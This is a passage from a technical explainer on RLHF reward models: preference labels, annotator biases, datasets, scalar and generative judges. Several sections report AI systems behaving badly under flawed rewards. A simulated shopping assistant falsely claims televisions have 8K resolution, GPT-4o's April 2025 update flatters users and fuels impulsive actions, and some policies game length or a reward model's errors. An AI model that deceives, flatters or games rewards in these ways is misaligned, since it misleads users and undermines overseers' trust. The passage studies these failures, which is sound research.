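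In ordinary RLHF, it makes almost no difference whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The whole response counts as one action and the task ends there, so the same response is best either way. The distinction could matter if developers trained a model on long conversations by adding up the scores for each turn. A positive constant in the scores would then reward the model for keeping the conversation going. Knox and colleagues made this argument about language models but did not run experiments on them.

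Judging an unfinished response also requires an assumption about who will finish it. A strong mathematician may be able to complete a half-written proof that a weak one could not. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) therefore distinguishes the advantage under the best policy from a version of regret that assumes the policy that generated the segment will also continue it.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this version on language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. Their method, RePO, takes the log-ratio from the DPO loss and subtracts a penalty for how far the policy that wrote the response departs from the best policy over the remaining steps. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, RePO won 36.6 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, after a correction for length. This compares with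 23.9 per cent for DPO and 34.7 per cent for KTO, which learns from separate good and bad labels instead of pairs. In mathematics, where an automatic check decided which solution counted as preferred, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RePO beat DPO on four of five tests but lost to KTO on all five. The results show that the loss can be useful, but they don't show that people judge text by regret, because the preference data were synthetic in both cases.

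### Judging before the outcome is known

Annotators usually rate advice before anyone has acted on it, so they have to guess how it will turn out. The response itself can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products. The customer could learn these features only by asking. A purchase that did not meet the customer's needs scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price.

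Liang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant on ratings from a customer played by a language model. When the customer rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before giving a rating, satisfaction and true value rose together. Because the customer was simulated, the experiment shows how the problem can arise but not how often real shoppers would be fooled. The researchers also ran a study with people, who made better choices and were more satisfied with the assistant trained on delayed ratings.

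The way developers ask for a judgement also affects the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) kept the reward in a driving game fixed and tried to change how people used it to make choices. Training people to judge by regret or by partial return brought their choices close to the preference model they were taught. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other research in which annotators overrode their own judgement because they believed they were teaching an AI system. The researchers argue that preference labels are better understood as answers to a survey than as readings of a stable underlying preference.

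### How often annotators agree

In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63 per cent of the time. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time.

Agreement between annotators limits how accurate a reward model can appear. If two annotators agree on 73 per cent of pairs, a model that always picks the majority's favourite will match a single annotator's label between 73 and 84 per cent of the time. The higher figure applies if the majority is the same size on every pair, and the lower one if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. At 63 per cent agreement, the range is 63 to 75 per cent. A ranking accuracy of 75 per cent may therefore be close to the best possible on labels of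 this kind.

Some disagreement between annotators reflects different preferences rather than error. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer blunt answers nine times out of ten, and the other 40 per cent prefer them only two times out of ten. Then 62 per cent of labels favour the blunt answer, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of 0.49. That gap corresponds to a mild preference, which neither group has. A policy that maximises this reward will give blunt answers to everyone, and a change in the mix of annotators could reverse the result.

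The choice of annotators matters, and they have often come from a narrow group. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and selected them partly for how well they agreed with its researchers. Kirk and colleagues studied a wider group for the 2024 PRISM dataset, recruiting 1,500 people from 75 countries and linking their ratings of 21 language models to information about each participant. They found that the choice of participants affects which models appear best.

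### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

Random mistakes mostly add noise to the reward, but biases that annotators share push it in a consistent direction. Comparisons make these biases hard to spot because two responses usually differ in many ways. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student wanted smaller classes, not a name that comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard preference model lacks this background knowledge, so it treats every difference as a possible reason. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted people's later choices better when they restricted the model to a few meaningful differences.

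Length is the best-known example in language models. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so a preference for them is partly reasonable, but a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning in their experiments.

Confidence has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive responses were and found that this skewed how many factual errors annotators noticed. Annotators who cannot check a claim must judge it mostly by how it sounds, so more time or access to sources would probably help them more than more careful instructions.

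The third bias favours responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed existing human comparisons and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. People also sometimes chose a well-written response that endorsed a mistaken belief over one that corrected it. This bias is likely to be stronger when the rater is also the user.

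### Paid, filtered and mined judgements

Developers can pay people to compare responses, use language models to label and filter much larger collections, or look for signs of satisfaction in real conversations.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, released in 2025, contains about 40,000 comparisons by paid annotators, covering general questions, science, code and several languages. Several people judged each pair, and NVIDIA kept the judgements that agreed most, up to three per pair. Dropping the others removes careless answers but also some real disagreement. Skywork-Reward-V2, also from 2025, was trained on 26 million pairs selected from a collection of 40 million. People verified a small part of the labels, and language models used those examples to label and filter the rest.

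*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took its data from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The researchers used a language model to infer how satisfied users were with each response from the message they sent next. In a sample of 10,000 of these messages, 82 per cent contained no clear feedback, 17 per cent were negative and only 1 per cent were positive. To get more positive examples, the researchers also counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction, although some people ask them because the first answer was unclear.

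| | HelpSteer3-Preference | Skywork-Reward-V2 | WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Paid annotators | People for a small part, language models for the rest | Chatbot users, as interpreted by a language model |
| Training data | About 40,000 pairs | 26 million pairs | 186,000 single responses on a four-level scale |
| Reported result | 82.4% on RM-Bench, 73.7% on JudgeBench | Best published results on seven benchmarks at release | 77.2% on RM-Bench, 66.0% on JudgeBench |

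The benchmarks in the table measure how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The HelpSteer3 models had 70 billion parameters and the larger WildReward model had 8 billion, so the results do not show which kind of data is best. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, WildReward scored 69.7 per cent, while none of the eight older reward models in the comparison scored above 62.8 per cent. On RewardBench, a more general test, WildReward scored 86.0 per cent and the best of the older models scored 95.1 per cent.

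Real conversations have two advantages over paid comparisons. They involve more people, and Peng and colleagues found that their reward model improved when they drew the same amount of data from ten times as many users. Each label also applies to a single response, which gives the model some basis for comparing scores across prompts. On a mixed set of prompts, WildReward was better than conventional reward models at separating responses that users liked from those they disliked.

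The main danger is that users also punish correct responses. Many complained when a chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that penalised these refusals, about 0.3 per cent of the dataset. Without the corrections, the 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on prompts that called for a refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent. Its accuracy on harmless prompts that looked sensitive rose from 72.0 to 97.0 per cent, because it favoured answering almost everything.

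Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B. During training, the model generated responses, WildReward scored them, and the researchers applied DPO to the best and worst. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 55.7 to 63.5 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent when ArmoRM, an older reward model, scored the responses. They did not try full reinforcement learning, which would have been more likely to exploit any errors in the reward.

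### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback probably contributed to a failure in ChatGPT that OpenAI has described. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

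The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considers this feedback generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish tests that separate the effects of the changes, so the case does not show that the thumbs reward alone would have caused the problem.

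OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just added to the reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

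On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI responded by changing the model's system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when user trials look good.

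## Reward networks that score a response directly

Most reward models are language models with the final layer replaced. As a language model reads a text, it computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which represents the token in the context of everything before it. The final layer normally turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Developers remove that layer and attach a much smaller one, the scalar head, which turns the hidden state into one number:

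r̂(x, y) = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the response, w is a list of weights with the same length as h, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying h and w entry by entry and adding up the results. The score comes from the last token because these models process text from left to right, so no earlier hidden state contains information about the whole response.

### Tracing one response

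Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost and the response is 150 tokens long. The program joins the prompt and response into one text, adds a token that marks the end, and runs the text through the network once. It usually scores many responses together and pads the shorter ones with blank tokens, so Lambert's code for a standard reward model finds the last real token in each text. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the hidden state at that token typically has 4,096 entries. If it had only three, with h = (0.8, −1.0, 0.4), w = (1.0, −0.2, 0.5) and b = 0, the score would be 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2. The network scores every other response separately in the same way.

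Training with the Bradley–Terry loss usually updates both w and the layers below it. *CRISP* (2026), which trained reward models to judge culturally appropriate behaviour, updated all of these parameters for two epochs instead of the usual one. The constant b cancels out of this loss, so developers can set it afterwards. For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose a value that gave the example answers its annotators had written an average score of zero.

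The weights in w start out random. The standard choice, described in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026), is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(d + 1), where d is the length of the hidden state. When d is 4,096, a typical weight is about 0.016, which keeps the first scores close to 1 in size if the entries of h are too. Weights of zero would give every response the same score and leave the layers below without a gradient on the first step. There is little published evidence on how much the exact choice affects the finished model.

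When the scores are centred by subtracting a constant from all of them, the constant mostly cancels out during policy training. In PPO, rescaling the scores acts like changing the KL penalty. Where zero falls matters more when a training recipe gives zero a special meaning, as Amazon's does.

### Choosing the base model

In December 2024, about half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, tested this choice by training 40 chat models as reward models on the same data. Replacing the Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size raised the score by 3 to 14 per cent, and models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families consistently beat their Llama counterparts.

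The base model's earlier training also matters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9 on RewardBench when Ahrabian and colleagues used it straight after pre-training, and 84.2 when they used a version with supervised fine-tuning. Most of the gain came on safety and difficult chat questions. Further alignment training of the base model lowered the score by 3 to 5 per cent. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that gains on RewardBench above a score of about 80 do not reliably carry over to other tests.

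Larger reward models tend to be better when trained on the same data. Across seven benchmarks, Liu and colleagues' models based on Qwen3 averaged 70.9 per cent with 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 with 1.7 billion, 77.8 with 4 billion and 79.3 with 8 billion. But better data can matter more than size. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the best older model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8.

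The evidence is less consistent across model families. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 20-billion one, and Skywork's 8-billion model beat its 27-billion one. But on Liu and colleagues' seven benchmarks, the older 27-billion Skywork model beat the 8-billion one by 71.2 to 69.1.

Larger reward models also did better in two studies of tasks with checkable answers. In *CodeScaler* (2026), policies trained against code reward models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 35.4, 37.2 and 38.6 on coding tests. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) found that best-of-n sampling on mathematics problems badly exploited the errors of a 1-billion-parameter reward model. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the same test kept rising as n grew.

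### Preferences inherited from the base model

Training on human comparisons may not overwrite everything a reward model's base model learned in pre-training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had used this method to compare two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

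Ten leading reward models showed the same pattern across 54 versions of the question. Those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The word probabilities of the underlying language models already differed in this way after pre-training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the two bases, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even with that many, reward models based on Qwen still differed from both of the others.

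The differences were moderate, and most measurements concern one-word answers, so it is unclear how much they affect a trained policy's ordinary responses. The differences would be easy to miss because all ten reward models ranked highly on RewardBench.

### Several scores instead of one

Developers have changed the head in several ways:

| Design | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Prompt and response | One score |
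| Attributes with a gate | Prompt and response | 19 attribute scores, combined using weights that depend on the prompt |
| Quantiles | Prompt and response | A distribution of possible scores |
| Steerable | Prompt, response and example comparisons | A utility and a confidence |
| Outcome reward model | Prompt and solution | The chance of a correct final answer, at every token |
| Process reward model | Prompt and solution split into steps | A judgement of each step |

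The best-known model with attribute scores is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They froze an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from the last hidden state. A second small network, the gate, reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and produces 19 positive weights that sum to one. The gate can therefore give safety a large weight for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and a small one for a mathematics problem.

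Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues corrected each of them before combining them:

r′_i = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity
r̂(x, y) = Σ_i g_i(x) · r′_i

Here g_i(x) is the gate's weight for attribute i. They chose each λ_i so that the corrected rating was uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset, though the two may still be correlated in responses that a policy writes later. They then trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

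ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from. It also used additional data, so the new design may not explain the whole gain. The advantage did not last on broader tests, where ArmoRM averaged 67.4 per cent across the seven benchmarks in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, less than that project's standard model with 0.6 billion parameters. ArmoRM's separate ratings make it easier to see why a response scored well. But the gate's weights change with the prompt, so *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, does not reduce them to a single list.

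### Distributions and adjustable preferences

A single score cannot distinguish a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that people either love or hate. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) addresses this by giving each attribute several linear layers, each of which predicts a different quantile of the rating, such as the value that only 10 per cent of ratings fall below. A gate then combines the attributes' distributions. The spread reflects how much ratings of similar responses varied in the training data, so it may be too narrow for an unfamiliar kind of response.

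*VRM*, by Liu and colleagues, uses distributions inside the network but still produces one score. The prompt determines a distribution over the weights of different objectives, and the prompt and response together determine a distribution over features such as coherence. The network draws a sample from each distribution and combines the two. The ratings used in training came from GPT-4, so the weights reflect how GPT-4 weighs the objectives more than how people do.

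Hong and colleagues' reward model can change its preferences without retraining, because its input includes example comparisons that show what the user prefers. The head gives each response a utility u and a confidence score s. For two responses, the program computes

μ = σ(u₁ − u₂)
τ = 1 + log(1 + exp(s₁)) + log(1 + exp(s₂))

μ is the usual Bradley–Terry probability that the first response wins, and τ measures how certain the model is about that probability. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. If the utility gap is 0.8, μ is 0.69. The standard deviation around it is 0.23 when τ is 3 and 0.08 when τ is 30.

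The loss includes a penalty for moving away from complete uncertainty that weakens as the number of examples, N, grows. The loss on a pair is therefore smallest at a finite utility gap, log(1 + N/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, this gap is 0.7 for one example and 2.8 for sixteen. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap grows. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5 to 70.8 per cent with more examples. The 4-billion-parameter Skywork model reached 81.6 per cent without any examples, although its developers used hundreds of times as much training data.

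Changes to the head or the loss probably do little for general accuracy. The Skywork team compared several 27-billion-parameter reward models derived from Gemma 2, and the original, with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, had the best average. The team acknowledges that this result covers only one series of models.

### Scores for each token or step

Reward models for reasoning often give more than one score per response. According to Lambert, an outcome reward model applies its head at every token and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p_t is the predicted probability at token t, the loss for a solution of T tokens is

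L = −(1/T) Σ_t [ c log p_t + (1 − c) log(1 − p_t) ]

Each solution has its own label, so training does not require pairs. But every token in a solution gets that solution's label, so a correct first step in a failed solution counts as wrong.

A process reward model scores a response at the end of each step, typically marking the step as correct, neutral or incorrect. It can locate an error, but people or an automated method must label the individual steps used to train it. This approach suits mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers. It is much less clear what counts as a correct step in other kinds of writing, such as a condolence letter.

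### Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe

Reward models that output a single scalar score are still in use. For the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model as released and collected no new human labels. Each round of training used 768 prompts with five responses each. The reward model ran on one computing node, and the policy was trained on eight others.

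Before training, the researchers scored the responses in three public preference datasets:

| Dataset | Valid pairs | Average score, preferred / rejected | Average tokens, preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 / 12.08 | 1,055 / 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 / 2.95 | 439 / 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 / −8.41 | 79 / 73 |

As Chang and colleagues note, the scores have no common zero, so the table does not show that HH-RLHF contains the worst responses. The gaps are also too large to be literal log-odds. The average gap of about 4.2 on HH-RLHF would mean that 98 per cent of people agree with the label, whereas Anthropic reported 63 per cent agreement.

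Chang and colleagues trained on the HH-RLHF prompts. In an earlier run, they had not filtered out empty and otherwise degenerate examples, and the model became noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. In the final run, the other abilities they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

Responses had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, so the researchers added a length penalty. It lowers the score of an overlong response only if the raw score is positive. This makes the penalty depend partly on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Adding 5 to every score would normally make no difference, but here it would extend the penalty to more responses. The published results do not include a run without the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

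### What a single forward pass handles badly

A scalar reward model does a fixed amount of computation per token, however hard the response is to judge. It cannot write out intermediate results, run code or go back to check a claim. This is probably part of why Chang and colleagues found its scores unreliable on prompts with complex constraints, where a good judge would check the requirements one by one. Reward models that generate text can write out these checks before giving a verdict.

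Scalar reward models can also miss subtle flaws in fluent answers. For *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), two lawyers prepared sound answers to questions on law, policy and compliance, and a language model rewrote each answer with one flaw while keeping its length and structure. With existing general-purpose examples added, the dataset had 1,203 pairs. Eight open scalar models preferred the sound answer in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of the test pairs. When the flaw was the removal of necessary caveats, their accuracy ranged from 21 to 77 per cent. Larger models were not always more accurate, as one with 20 billion parameters did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

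Some of these errors are easy to correct because the head is so simple. Liu and colleagues collected pairs on which a reward model preferred the flawed answer. They averaged the difference between the two hidden states to get a direction for each type of flaw, then subtracted the component of w along those directions. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by an average of 21.1 points without any retraining, but there were some losses elsewhere. In one 8-billion-parameter model, for example, accuracy on polished but faulty answers fell from 84.5 to 79.8 per cent.

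## Reward models that generate their verdict as text

A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer, which a scalar reward model discards. It reads a prompt with one or more responses and writes its judgement in ordinary tokens, such as "A", "7" or a paragraph of criticism followed by a grade. Researchers often call such a model a judge. Some judges give their verdict straight away, while others reason in writing first, which lets them use more computation on harder cases.

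Any capable chat model can judge answers without special training. DeepSeek used its V3 model to judge the model's own answers to open-ended questions, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3's average score on RewardBench as 87.0. The score rose to 89.6 when it judged each case six times and took the majority verdict. Small models are much weaker judges until developers train them on preferences.

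### Training a judge

The simplest method is supervised learning on the verdict. If a person preferred response A, the program minimises

L = −log π_φ(A | instructions, x, y_A, y_B)

where φ stands for the judge's parameters. If the tokens "A" and "B" share all the probability, this equals −log σ(z_A − z_B), where z_A and z_B are the network's raw outputs for the two tokens. The loss therefore has the same form as Bradley–Terry, but the network reads both responses together instead of scoring each separately. Its verdict can also depend on which response comes first, so developers usually train it on both orders.

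Judges that reason are harder to train by imitation, because preference datasets rarely contain reasoning. Developers instead use reinforcement learning and reward verdicts that match the human label, as they would reward correct answers to a mathematics problem. Suppose a judge makes eight attempts at one comparison and six reach the labelled verdict. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, GRPO gives each matching attempt an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the others about −1.73. Because the label is a human choice rather than a fact, training sometimes penalises a reasonable verdict.

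Ratings allow partial credit. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives this reward for a judge with 235 billion parameters:

R = −10 · (1 if the format is wrong) − |h₁ − h₁*| − |h₂ − h₂*| − |s − s*|

Here h₁ and h₂ are the judge's helpfulness ratings for the two responses, from 1 to 5. The comparative rating s runs from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better), and asterisks mark the human values. If the judge writes h₁ = 4, h₂ = 2 and s = 2 where people gave 5, 2 and 1, its reward is −2. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns AI agents that handle private information, instead trains a judge to predict the average of several annotators' votes on a scale from −2 to +2, so the target is close to zero when annotators are evenly split.

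Another approach starts by imitating a stronger judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) first trained small judges to reproduce the reasoning and grades of gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They then applied reinforcement learning, which mainly fixed formatting, reducing the share of unusable outputs from 5–10 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

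### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict can reinforce bad reasoning, because a guess between two responses is right half the time, whereas a guessed answer to a mathematics problem is nearly always wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with those that people had written for HelpSteer3. The critique was flawed in 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In one example, a judge declared two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and chose the better-structured one, while the human critic chose the same account because the other contained errors. A language model compared the critiques to produce these percentages, and a sound critique may make different points from the human one.

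Wang and colleagues changed the reward to take account of the critique:

| Judge's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right verdict, critique matches the human one | 1 + λ |
| Right verdict, critique does not match | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
| Invalid format | −1 |

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the value of a good critique. To decide whether two critiques match, GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from each and measures their overlap. On 49 critiques the researchers labelled by hand, this method was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for asking GPT-5 mini directly whether the critique was correct.

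Few datasets contain human critiques, so the researchers also trained a scalar model to predict the critique reward for examples that lacked a human critique. They kept updating this model as the judge's writing changed. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, adding the critique reward improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points, but made each training step 26 per cent longer.

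The effect on a policy was larger. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with this judge and one with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts. Four language models compared the two copies' answers on Arena-Hard v2. On average, the copy trained with this judge won 52.3 per cent of the time and lost 39.4 per cent. Its answers were also shorter, so it did not win by writing more.

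### Turning text into a reward

The policy gradient needs a number, and there are several ways to get one from a judge:

| Method | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The judge gives "A", the new response, a probability of 80 per cent against a reference response | 0.8 |
| Parsed grade | The judge writes "7" | 7 |
| Expected grade | The judge gives "7" a probability of 60 per cent and "8" 40 per cent | 7.4 |
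| Vote | Six of eight sampled verdicts favour the response | 0.75 |
| Rank | The response beats two of the three others in its group | 2 |

The probability of the verdict token is a poor reward when the judge reasons first. Once the judge has written that response A is more accurate, the verdict "A" is almost certain, so the reward is near 1 even if the decision was close. Sampling several verdicts recovers some information about how close it was, but the judge has to reason again for each one.

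Whole-number grades produce many ties, and a group in which every response gets a 7 gives GRPO no training signal. Liu and colleagues therefore used the expected grade. NVIDIA broke ties with the judge's comparative rating. If both responses get a 4 and the comparative rating is 2, the first score rises by 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 and the second falls by 1.5. NVIDIA also arranged the 16 responses to each prompt in a circle and compared each one only with its neighbours. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair, and each response appeared once first and once second.

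Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that generative judges are better at ranking responses than at scoring them. Their method, Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), rewards a response for the number of others in its group that it beats:

r̂(x, y_i) = α · Σ_{j≠i} 1[ y_i beats y_j ]

The expression in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and α sets the scale. For four responses with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, GRPO's advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the verdicts form a cycle, the program looks for the ranking that overrules the fewest votes.

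Any consistent ranking of four responses gives the same set of advantages, whether the responses are nearly identical or very different. The win count therefore doesn't reliably measure how much better one response is than another, although Wang and colleagues present it as such a measure. A variant of RRC partly avoids this problem by comparing each response with a fixed set of anchors, which are responses sampled from a reference model. Similar responses tend to beat the same anchors and so get similar rewards.

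The researchers tested these methods by training Llama 3.1 8B with an 8-billion-parameter judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy won 35.8 per cent of comparisons with token probabilities as the reward, 38.7 per cent with ranks within the group, and 39.4 per cent with anchors. Using eight votes per comparison with anchors raised the win rate to 41.3 per cent. With a scalar reward model trained on the same preference labels, the policy won 33.2 per cent, though only the generative judge had also learned from the annotators' written explanations.

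Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 calls to the judge, while comparing each response with eight anchors takes 128. Anchors need fewer calls only for larger groups, because the number of calls grows in proportion to group size rather than to its square.

### Written criteria

A judge can also grade a response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the prompt. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write the rubrics before training started, so that the same criteria applied to every response to a prompt. Each criterion i has a weight w_i, and a judge marks it as met (v_i = 1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). The rubric score is the weighted average:

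s_rubric = Σ w_i v_i / Σ w_i

Separate marks may not reflect how well a response works as a whole, so the judge also gives an overall grade from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. Where a prompt sets a hard limit, such as a maximum length, a short program checks whether the response meets it. Suppose a response fully meets a criterion of weight 3, partly meets one of weight 2 and fails one of weight 1. Its rubric score is 0.67. With an overall grade of 8 and equal weights for the components, the reward is 0.73. If the prompt also had a word limit and the response broke it, the reward would be 0.49.

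This method raised the accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 87.5 to 91.1 per cent on RM-Bench, and its score from 61.8 to 71.0 on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions. When used as a reward for training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, it raised the policy's creative writing score from 59.4 to 79.8. The policy also followed every instruction in 35.9 per cent of prompts on IFBench, a test of checkable instructions, up from 29.4 per cent. Weng and colleagues used no human preference labels, so the policy learned to produce responses that language models rate highly, and the result does not show that people would agree with those ratings.

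DeepSeek-V4 also uses rubrics, and its policy serves as its own judge. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek first trains specialist models for different domains with GRPO, applying reinforcement learning to both their answers and their grading. It then trains one final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists. DeepSeek says the judge scores more robustly because it can use the policy's full reasoning ability.

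In DeepSeek's own tests of Chinese creative writing, V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing quality 77.5 per cent of the time. On the most demanding writing prompts, it lost to Claude Opus 4.5 by 45.9 to 52.0 per cent. These figures reflect all of V4's training, so they do not isolate the effect of the reward model. Using the same network for writing and grading also carries a risk, because mistakes it cannot detect while writing may also go undetected when it grades.

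### What reasoning buys and what it costs

Reasoning helps most with difficult comparisons. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that can either answer immediately or reason first. It scored 80.3 on RM-Bench when it answered immediately and 88.2 when it reasoned first, compared with 82.6 for the scalar Skywork model of the same size. Skywork did slightly better on RewardBench and JudgeBench, but Wu and colleagues used only 20,000 preference pairs, a tiny fraction of Skywork's training data. Reasoning may let a judge learn from far less preference data.

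Generating a verdict as text takes more computation than producing a scalar score. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a judge could write up to 4,096 tokens about a response of at most 2,048. Running the judges took four computing nodes, as many as training the policy. The scalar reward model in Rufus-Air needed an eighth as many nodes as its policy.

Wu and colleagues reduced the number of tokens a judge generates by making it reason only when its verdict was uncertain. The judge computes the probabilities of the verdicts "A" and "B". If they are close, and other tokens also have unusually high probabilities, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt. The judge has learned to reason when the prompt contains that word. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 84.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 84.2 when it always reasoned, and used 22.5 per cent fewer tokens. On JudgeBench, where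 most cases are hard, it used only 6.2 per cent fewer.

Other hybrids pass written reasoning to a scalar head. Early versions learned to imitate critiques from stronger models, but those critiques were not necessarily the ones that helped the head most. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, therefore trained both parts towards the same goal:

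maximise E[ log P(correct ranking | x, responses, z) ]

Here z is the reasoning that the first network writes, and the second network uses it to compute the scores that determine P. Suppose the second network gives the labelled preference a probability of 0.69 after reading one critique and 0.90 after reading another. The rewards are −0.37 and −0.11, so training makes the second critique more likely. The objective does not require the reasoning to make sense to a person.

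The researchers compared four designs based on the same 4-billion-parameter model. PPE Correctness, in the last column, tests whether a reward model picks correct answers to questions that can be checked:

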